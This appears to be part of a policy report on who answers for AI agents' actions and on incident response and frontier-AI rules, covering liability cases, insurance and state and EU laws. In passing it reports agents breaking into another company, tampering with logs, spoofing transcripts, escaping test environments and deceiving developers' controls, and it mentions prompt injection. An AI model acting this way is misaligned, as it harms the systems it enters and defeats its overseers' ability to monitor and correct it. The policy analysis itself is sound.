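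He is partly right on the substance. The agencies do tell developers to notify affected parties, share timelines and transcripts with them, and open a channel for their reports. But these duties are voluntary, so victims can't enforce them. A hospital that finds an unknown agent in its network also needs advice on how to identify the agent and whom to call. NIST's general guidance on incident response, Special Publication 800-61 (NIST, 2025), would help with the intrusion but wasn't written with agents in mind.

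CISA says the practices focus on developers because they are particularly for "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards" and other high-risk systems that aren't public. That matches what happened at OpenAI. A developer can also stop an escaped agent at its source, which a victim can't do.

The voluntary status is harder to defend after a delay of 84 days. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That would slowly give them some force. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. Another bill, from Senator Edward Markey, would create a five-member board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents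 and emerging risks from AI. Neither bill would directly help an Australian agency.

Excluding injected instructions makes sense for research on control. If an agent misbehaves on its own, its developer may need to train the model differently. If a criminal injects instructions, the deployer may need better filters and tighter permissions. Counting both kinds of incident together would make it harder to tell whether agents were becoming less controllable.

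Responders, though, can't make this distinction in time for it to be useful. An engineer who sees an agent copying confidential files can't know whether it read a malicious email or acted on its own. Either way, she has to stop it, revoke its keys and save the logs. Mandiant found in tests that prompt injection remains a primary way to attack companies' AI systems, so a deployer that prepared only for control incidents would miss a large part of the danger.

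NIST plans to fill some of this gap by revising SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, which should include prompt injection, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that cause harm. MeriTalk reports that NIST may also update its guidance on logs but has set no deadlines for any of these changes.

### Japan's approach

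Japan's AI Safety Institute published its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) nine months before the American practices. The book starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", because AI systems change their behaviour during operation and nobody can identify every risk in advance. It recommends stronger detection and containment alongside prevention. The institute describes the book as a conceptual framework and says in the summary that it isn't a list of best practices.

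The institute assesses AI systems on observability and controllability. Observability is how well people can monitor a system's data, internal state and reasons for its decisions in real time, and controllability is how far they can limit the effects of its behaviour. Without controllability, people can see the damage a system is doing but can't limit it. Poor observability leads to excessive countermeasures, as when a bank shuts down every agent because it can't tell which one is making bad payments. Deployers therefore have a practical reason to invest in logs, since good records let them shut down fewer agents.

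Japan's definition of an AI incident is also much broader. It covers behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or an organisation will tolerate. It applies regardless of who instructed the agent, so it could include a prompt injection, Google's mistaken target and the gym customer's lost place. But two organisations could classify the same event differently because they tolerate different risks, which would make the definition awkward for mandatory reporting.

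The two governments differ on how much to rely on AI during an incident. The Japanese institute envisages an "incident judge", an AI that works out the cause of an incident and decides how to contain it. The American agencies allow automatic shutdown but want people to verify the key facts. Automation would help when an agent makes 250 calls a minute, but an AI judge relying on the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident would have been using some spoofed evidence.

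## Who answers for what an agent does

Suppose a company's AI agent for paying invoices sends $8,000 to a stranger, and the small supplier that should have received the money can't pay its own staff that month. A manager has to explain the mistake and prevent another. If the company is a bank, its regulator can ask whether it had adequate controls and penalise it if it didn't. The supplier wants its money, and perhaps compensation for the trouble with its staff, so it needs a legal claim against somebody.

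People use "accountability" for a manager's responsibility to her employer, a firm's duty to its regulator and liability to someone harmed, though each follows different rules. Authorities have given detailed advice about managers' responsibilities but much less about suppliers'.

### A named owner

The Government of Canada tells departments to make a named role responsible for each agent's outcomes and monitoring, and to name a delegate for absences. The person in that role, the agent's owner, remains accountable even when the agent acts alone within its approved permissions. If the owner changes jobs, the department must pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over. This addresses a common problem in large organisations, where software keeps running after everyone who understood it has left.

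The guide is less explicit about an agent that exceeds its permissions, though an owner responsible for monitoring would presumably answer for that too. The owner also needs the power to change or stop the agent. Without that power, she is in much the same position as reviewers who take the blame for systems they can't realistically check.

The Paypers reports that under the November 2026 expectations of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built the AI system or bought it. A director could therefore have to answer to the FCA for an agent she has never used. Firms must also show that they understand how autonomous a system is, what risks it creates and which controls it needs.

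Neither arrangement determines what the unpaid supplier can recover. The company still owes the supplier $8,000, because paying a stranger doesn't cancel the debt. Compensation for the missed payroll is harder to get, and someone with no contract, such as the gym customer who lost her place on a waiting list, may have no claim. A Singaporean minister said in January 2026 that it was too early to assign liability for an agent's errors, though consumer law still applies. A shopper misled by a store's agent may therefore have a claim against the store, but it is less clear how the store, the agent's builder and the model's developer would share the cost.

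### The argument for an accountability gap

The law usually holds people responsible for risks they could have known about and controlled. Reed and colleagues argue that autonomous AI makes both harder. An agent chooses its own means, so its user can't predict everything it will do, and the agent can't reliably explain afterwards why it acted as it did. If nobody could foresee or prevent a particular error, it is hard to say who was at fault.

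The FCA's board asked an executive director, Sheldon Mills, to lead a review of how AI could transform retail financial services, including systems that the FCA describes as starting transactions and carrying out decisions within agreed limits. The Mills Review warns that the regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible for the effects of AI-mediated decisions.

The supply chain makes this worse, because the company that uses an agent may have built neither the agent nor its model. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why that company may not know about a risk: a supplier may keep it confidential, a supplier may not have noticed it, or it may arise only when the parts work together.

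Suppose the invoice agent's model sometimes confuses similar company names in long documents. The agent's builder shortens old emails to save memory, which removes the addresses that would tell two companies apart. The company using the agent buys from both Northgate Supplies and Northgate Supply. Each decision is reasonable, but together they lead the agent to send money to the wrong account.

Reed and colleagues also point out that if liability depends on actual knowledge, companies have an incentive not to monitor their agents closely, because monitoring creates evidence that they knew about a fault. A company that barely monitors its agent can plausibly claim ignorance. A court can reduce this incentive by asking what the company should have known, which the law of negligence already allows.

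The argument is strongest when it concerns blame for a specific error. Reed and colleagues accept that users may still foresee general categories of risk, and for many legal purposes that is enough. A company can know that its agent will eventually misread an invoice without knowing which one. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would also find it harder to claim that an agent's escape from a test environment was unforeseeable. The law can also require someone to pay even when no one is obviously to blame.

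### Why the deployer might pay anyway

The most natural party to hold responsible for an agent's actions is the deployer, who decided to use it. The deployer benefits from the agent, sets its permissions and could have kept a person in the job. The person harmed usually had no say in whether the agent was used.

Data protection authorities have largely followed this reasoning. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is responsible for processing it. Reed and colleagues argue that deciding to use an autonomous system is a decision about how to process data, so the organisation can't blame the system for what follows. The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, arguing that no human had personally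 decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

The best-known private case is *Moffatt v Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, although the policy on another page of the airline's website didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

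*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the chatbot gave information but took no action. The case also doesn't establish that a deployer is always liable. Air Canada lost because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a company with good evidence of testing and monitoring might have had a better defence.

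California has since written part of the tribunal's reasoning into law. A statute in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that anyone could have foreseen it, so liability is not automatic.

Data protection law and the FCA's principles require firms to achieve certain outcomes, and in theory the reason for a failure is irrelevant. But Reed and colleagues point out that regulators tend to be lenient towards firms that followed their guidance. They describe the practical standard as something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. A firm that meets this standard might avoid a fine but still have to compensate a customer.

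### Employee, legal agent, tool or product

Lawyers often approach a new technology by comparing it to something the law already covers. Four comparisons are common for AI agents. Treating the agent as an employee, a legal agent or a tool leaves liability with the company that uses it, though under different conditions, while treating it as a defective product moves liability to the manufacturer:

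| Comparison | Who would answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The employer, even if it was careful | The law looks for a person who committed a wrong |
| Legal agent | The principal, for acts within the agent's authority | An AI system can't accept duties or be sued for breaking them |
| Tool | The user, if careless | A careful user may owe nothing |
| Defective product | The manufacturer, without proof of fault | The rules exclude many financial losses and business claimants |

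An employer is generally liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. Reed and colleagues think the comparison between AI agents and employees fails because an agent is less predictable. It can confuse correlation with causation, and its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to detect. But employers are already liable for employees who behave unpredictably. The greater obstacle to applying this rule to AI agents in English law is that the employer's liability depends on a wrong by the employee, and an AI system can't commit one because it has no legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, took the same view of legal personality in its draft statement on AI harms, published for consultation in January 2026.

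An AI agent can also be compared to an agent in law, who acts for another person, the principal, and can make contracts on the principal's behalf. A human agent who exceeds her authority may be personally liable to the other party. An AI agent has no money and can't appear in court, so the other party loses that protection.

Treating the AI as a tool avoids the question of legal personality. But Reed and colleagues note that a user's liability for a tool, like liability for a human agent's actions, isn't absolute. It depends on which failures the user could foresee and what precautions it took. The accountability gap therefore returns for errors a careful user couldn't have expected.

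Product liability can extend responsibility to the companies that built the agent. The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a home agent turns off the heating during a frost and the pipes burst, the householder must prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once she shows that it is likely. She may also have a claim against the model's developer if the model was a defective component.

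Under the directive, a manufacturer can remain liable after sale for a defect that arises from a software update it controls, and a court can consider how the product's ability to learn affects its safety. The directive still exempts defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though countries may limit this exemption. Developers of unpredictable agents have an obvious reason to rely on it. Courts will have to decide whether a misreading that nobody had seen before counts as a known defect because language models are known to sometimes misread instructions.

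American courts have begun to test similar comparisons. In *Mobley v Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of software that employers used to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the discrimination claims to continue on the theory that the company itself had acted as the employers' legal agent. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, another federal judge held in May 2025 that a companion chatbot app could count as a product, at least for claims about its design. Both rulings let claims go forward without deciding whether the defendants were liable, and the parties in *Garcia* later settled.

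### An order for ten times the stock

A purchasing agent shows how these rules work together. Company A built the agent on company B's model. Company C, a garden retailer, tells the agent to order 500 lanterns at $20 each. The wholesaler sells lanterns singly and in boxes of ten, but the agent orders 500 boxes. C receives 5,000 lanterns and a bill for $100,000 instead of $10,000.

The wholesaler will want C to pay. Ordinary contract law tends to hold a business to what it appeared to agree to, and an order from C's account looks like an order from C. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which takes a similar approach. According to an analysis cited by Reed and colleagues, it makes the user responsible unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. A model law has no force until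 a country enacts it, but it indicates how legislators might approach the question.

C's best argument is therefore that the wholesaler should have noticed the mistake. An order for 5,000 lanterns looks like a mistake if C has ordered between 400 and 600 every spring for six years, but not if C is a new customer.

This becomes more difficult if the wholesaler also uses an agent to accept orders, because no person at either company has seen the number. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency platform, automated programs traded at about 250 times the market price, and the platform reversed the trades. The court held that the trades were binding. It decided whether one side had known about the other's mistake by looking at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. That approach suited deterministic programs,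 which followed his instructions. Nobody at the wholesaler wrote a rule for accepting 500 boxes, so a court would probably have to ask what the people who set up or supervised its agent should have anticipated.

Suppose C has to pay. It sells the 4,500 surplus lanterns for $12 each, losing $8 on each, or $36,000 in total. It then tries to recover the loss from A. C must prove what A promised, that A broke the promise, and that this caused the loss. C has a strong case if A promised that orders would match C's instructions. If A promised only reasonable care, C has to show what A did wrong, and it will need the agent's log to do so.

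| What the log shows | Who probably bears the $36,000 |
|---|---|
| C's buyer chose the boxed product | C |
| A's software removed the words "box of ten" before the model saw them | A, up to any cap in the contract |
| The model saw the words and ignored them | A if it promised accurate orders; otherwise perhaps C |
| The wholesaler changed the listing from single lanterns to boxes without warning | The wholesaler, if C can show that the listing was misleading |

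The accountability gap matters most in the third row. If A chose a good model and tested the agent carefully, A may have kept its promise, and C bears the loss even though C gave a clear instruction. A would argue that C could have capped the value of each order.

Even if C wins, the contract may limit how much it recovers. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability at a year's fees. If C pays A $500 a month, the cap is $6,000, and C still loses $30,000. English law lets a business challenge an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but C would then face another dispute over a fairly small sum.

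C would find it much harder to sue B. The two companies have no contract, and English courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. The Product Liability Directive doesn't help, because only individuals can claim under it and surplus stock isn't damaged property. B therefore mainly risks a claim from A, and their contract probably contains another cap on liability.

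### Bringing suppliers into regulation

Reed and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with the user and extend some duties to suppliers. They disclose that Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal doesn't look like a favour to Microsoft, since it would add to the duties of companies that supply AI.

Regulators could start with contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource certain functions to make sure their suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to premises and data. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers. C could use similar terms to require A to report known failures, though a small retailer has far less bargaining power than a bank. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist promising how an agent will behave because agents are so unpredictable. If they do, official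 guidance on what buyers should ask for would at least make it harder for suppliers to refuse.

The UK can regulate the largest suppliers more directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designated companies must assess themselves every year, test how they would cope in various scenarios and submit to an annual review by the regulator. Reed and colleagues expect all the major model developers to become candidates as banks come to depend on them. They also note that foreign governments may object and that a developer could face contradictory rules in many countries. The regime deals with disruption, so it wouldn't compensate C for its lanterns.

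A court or regulator still needs a standard for judging an agent's decision. Reed and colleagues suggest that the agent should perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation, and experienced buyers or doctors could assess whether it did. Most buyers would have questioned a bill ten times the usual size, so the purchasing agent would fail this test. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a similar test, based on careful and competent human drivers.

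The standard is less clear for an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people but different ones. Suppose human buyers get 20 orders in 1,000 wrong, each by a small amount, while the agent gets five wrong, one of them absurdly. C might sensibly prefer the agent. The overall record seems the better measure when deciding whether to approve an agent for use. A claimant will point to the absurd order, and a deployer that saves money on the 995 correct orders can more easily afford to pay for it.

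### Agents that act for consumers

Someone who uses a personal agent has the same problem as C, but with less money and usually no lawyer. Four British regulators cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Their joint statement of 30 October, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) explained what it expects of firms that bring these products to market.

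Regulators hold that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it", according to a passage quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). They want businesses to consider how consumers will give an agent permission, know when it is acting for them and put mistakes right. Businesses should also disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, such as commission that a shopping agent earns from one store.

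Consumers seem cautious for now. Lewis Silkin cites a survey in which 66% trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but the gap in trust between comparing prices and placing orders is large.

#### Consent and payments

Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA issued separate guidance for consumers alongside *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The guidance suggests that users can authorise an agent by approving each transaction or by letting it act within preset limits.

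The choice may affect who pays for a mistake. British law generally requires a bank to refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. But if a traveller lets her agent spend up to £500 on a hotel, and it books a non-refundable room in the wrong month for £420, the bank can argue that she authorised the payment because it was within her limit. She would then have to claim against the hotel or the agent's provider. A lower limit would reduce what she could lose, but it wouldn't make money lost within that limit any easier to recover.

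The FCA has left much of this to firms. According to The Paypers, it asked them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow. The FCA also plans to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, The Legal 500 reports. Until that framework is in place, two banks could treat the same traveller differently.

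#### When a technology company needs authorisation

In the UK, a company needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out regulated financial activities, even if it calls itself a technology provider. These activities may include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. A company may not need authorisation for an agent that explains a household's spending, but if the agent also recommends a loan and helps with the application, that might be credit broking. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) uses this example to show why a company has to repeat its legal assessment when an agent gains new abilities.

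Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain on the day the FCA published its expectations. *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse* (Seers, 2026) reports that the British version can renew car insurance, chase refunds and buy things online. Unlike the American version, it can't see users' bank balances or mortgages to give personalised financial guidance. Meta wants to connect it to British banking services after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Meta also changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA and agreed to voluntary monitoring by the ICO. These changes suggest that regulators can use existing powers to influence a product before it harms anyone, at least when the company is large and wants to stay on good terms with them.

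Businesses that add someone else's agent to their own service have less control. A supplier with a general right to update its software could suddenly give the agent a new power. A retailer might let an agent check an order's status but want to decide separately whether it may request refunds. The Legal 500 article recommends that the contract define what the agent does initially and how the parties approve changes.

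Personal agents also affect people who never agreed to use them. Malcolm (2026), an executive director at the ICO, gives the example of an agent that looks through someone's contacts to send invitations, in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*. Access to an inbox exposes everyone who has written to the user. One person's consent can't cover all of them, so the companies involved need another legal basis. Malcolm says the ICO will publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027.

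Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that the regulator wasn't asking for new powers over AI. But tools that give general information, without a recommendation for the individual, fall outside financial regulation, so a persuasive agent could influence a pension decision without giving what the law calls advice. Rathi said the boundary of regulation might eventually need to move, and that this was a question for society and Parliament.

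### Strict liability, insurance and legal status

A legislature could close much of the accountability gap through strict liability, which makes someone, such as the deployer, liable without proof of fault. Victims would not have to investigate the supply chain, and a deployer that expected to pay for every error would have good reason to limit its agent's permissions. The European Parliament proposed a similar rule for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, but it never became law. The European Commission proposed a narrower directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

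The main objection to strict liability for deployers is that they often can't fix the fault. If B's model misreads units, B can correct it once for everyone, while each retailer can only add checks around it. Strict liability for deployers pushes B to fix the model only if they can recover the cost from B, and contractual caps largely prevent that. A legislature could instead make A and B strictly liable alongside C, or refuse to enforce some of the caps. Small builders might then leave the market, because a company that earns $500 a month from a customer can't easily accept unlimited liability for what the customer buys.

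Compulsory insurance would ensure that there is money to compensate victims. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already a model. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or a software update was to blame. Insurers of AI agents would also have a reason to require logs and spending limits, and could charge careful deployers less.

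Insurance works best when losses happen independently, but agents built on the same model can fail together. Reed and colleagues warn that agents with similar models and training data may converge on the same behaviour, and that many firms rely on a few suppliers. If 10,000 retailers used C's purchasing agent and one faulty update cost each of them $36,000, the total would be $360 million, possibly within a day. An insurer could respond with high premiums, low limits or an exclusion for model failures, which would remove cover when people needed it most. Compulsory cover therefore seems more practical for narrow uses with measurable losses, such as payments, than for agents in general. Governments could also help insurers cover such losses, as some do for terrorism and floods.

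The most radical proposal is to give agents legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for the most autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Supporters can point out that companies aren't human but can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. A registered agent with its own fund could pay C's $36,000 without a dispute over whether A or B was at fault.

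Somebody would have to provide the fund, though, and if that were A or C, a compulsory deposit or insurance would achieve the same result. Legal status would also let a deployer put $10,000 into an agent, give it control of much larger sums and owe nothing more when it failed. Company law limits similar abuse partly by putting duties on directors, whom courts can fine or disqualify. An AI agent has no career or savings to lose, and its owner could quickly replace it with an identical copy.

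## Duties on the developers of the most capable systems

A claim over an agent's mistake usually starts with the deployer, who chose to use the agent and set its permissions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no deployer in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI was still testing them and no customer had limited their access or agreed to supervise them. Guidance for deployers could not have prevented the break-in, because it applies only once a product reaches an organisation that will use it.

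Developers also use their models internally before release. Engineers might let an unreleased model write code for the company's own servers or help train its successor. The developer is then also a deployer, but unlike a retailer's refund agent, its agent may be able to reach the model's weights. These are the model's numerical parameters, and anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere.

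No single deployer can assess all of a model's capabilities. The retailer can check whether its agent pays the right customers, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also has little reason to ask, since its customers only write about parcels. Another user of the same model might have worse intentions, and the developer can test for the dangerous capability with the safeguards switched off.

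### From a trigger to a rule for stopping

Rules for developers tend to combine some or all of six steps:

1. A trigger determines which models and companies owe the duties. None of the current triggers mentions AGI.
2. The developer assesses the model for particular dangers, such as help with weapons or cyber-attacks.
3. The results determine the safeguards. A model that is good at hacking might need stronger protection against theft and a filter on what users can request.
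4. Someone outside the company checks the tests, the safeguards or both.
5. The developer reports serious incidents to an authority.
6. A rule for stopping specifies when the developer must not train, release or keep running the model.

An error early in this sequence affects the later steps. If a developer sets its danger threshold too high in the second step, the stronger safeguards are never required, and an auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own policy will find nothing wrong.

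California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, the total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would do so alone. The law also covers a developer that has started a run and intends to reach the threshold, even if the model's capabilities are not yet known.

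A frontier developer below the law's $500 million revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't have to write a policy on catastrophic risk.

### Five instruments compared

In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these duties also apply to models released under an open licence, and that models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the safety and security chapter is specifically for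 models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code.

California's legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. To meet objections, it dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold above $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York then brought its own law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison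 Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and gave a new state office the power to write further rules.

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It follows the same model but also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. DLA Piper (2026) described this in July as the only such requirement in American AI law.

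The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a two-page voluntary commitment that President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

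| Step | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | As California | As California | "Frontier models", with no number |
| Assessment | Model evaluation and analysis of systemic risks | Against thresholds the developer sets; regular summaries on internal use | Framework as California | Framework as California | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment |
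| Safeguards | Must reduce systemic risks and secure the model | Those in the developer's framework | As California | As California | Internal controls |
| Outside checking | Independent evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Developer describes its use of third parties | As California | Annual audit | External auditor or evaluator |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | None |
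| Rule for stopping | Commission can restrict or recall a model; code bars proceeding if risk is unacceptable | None | None | None based on risk | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of annual turnover, or €15 million if higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| Dates | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | In force 1 January 2026 | In force 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed 29 September 2026 |

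The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $600 million, while a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue. The American laws therefore rely more on publicity and the threat of later lawsuits than on fines.

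The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final text has no such ban. Of the authorities in the table, only the European Commission has the legal power to take a model off the market because of its risks, and that power doesn't clearly extend to a model still in training.

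### Incidents that the state laws may miss

The reporting deadlines start only if an event counts as a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois list nearly the same four kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls. Deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

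As far as anyone has reported, the Hugging Face break-in fails the first three tests, because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth is arguable, because the agents tampered with logs while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills, not trying to provoke deception. The state could argue that hundreds of agents cooperating to break into another company plainly showed increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could respond that the agents were trying to pass an evaluation.

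It seems doubtful that the Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent entered a government health database, met even the fourth test, so California's 15-day reporting period might never have started. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to pass it to the organisation whose system the agent entered.

The EU code is better suited to these cases, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But a deadline works only if the company knows what its agents have done. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies had filed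 incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture.

### The EU's first enforcement test

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. More than 30 companies received them, some of them Chinese. The office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, and on 6 November it also asked how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

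Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act, which excludes research and testing before release, applies to an unreleased model like the main one behind the Hugging Face attack. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the law's reach. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official offered a compromise in which the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

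This interpretation would leave a strange gap, because a developer would have no duty to contain a model securely during a test but would become liable for failing to assess the risk as soon as containment failed. The Commission could avoid this by relying on the duties OpenAI has had since August 2025 for models already on sale. OpenAI could hardly assess the risks of those models properly without controlling the environment in which it tests and trains them. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, in which the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

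Virkkunen also told journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. The Act's text is less strict. It requires evaluation, and a recital mentions independent external testing "as appropriate". The voluntary code is stricter than the Act, but it excuses developers if their model closely resembles one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none.

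### Audits and the next Congress

Federal legislation could change all three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, uses the same trigger of 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That would address internal use more directly than any existing American law. Obernolte, a Republican,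 hasn't endorsed the changes, but Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

Industry groups want one national rulebook so that developers don't have to follow different definitions in every state. This argument is weaker for frontier models, because New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions. The three states' laws differ mainly on deadlines and audits, and a company can meet all three by following the strictest. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects to a proposal that would override state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

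### Company safety frameworks

Developers had written their own rules, known as safety frameworks, before legislators asked for them. A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

SB 53 made these policies partly binding. A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and not make misleading statements about its compliance. California can penalise a developer that breaks its framework. But the developer chooses the thresholds and may change them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can avoid a penalty by rewriting the framework before breaking it.

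#### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

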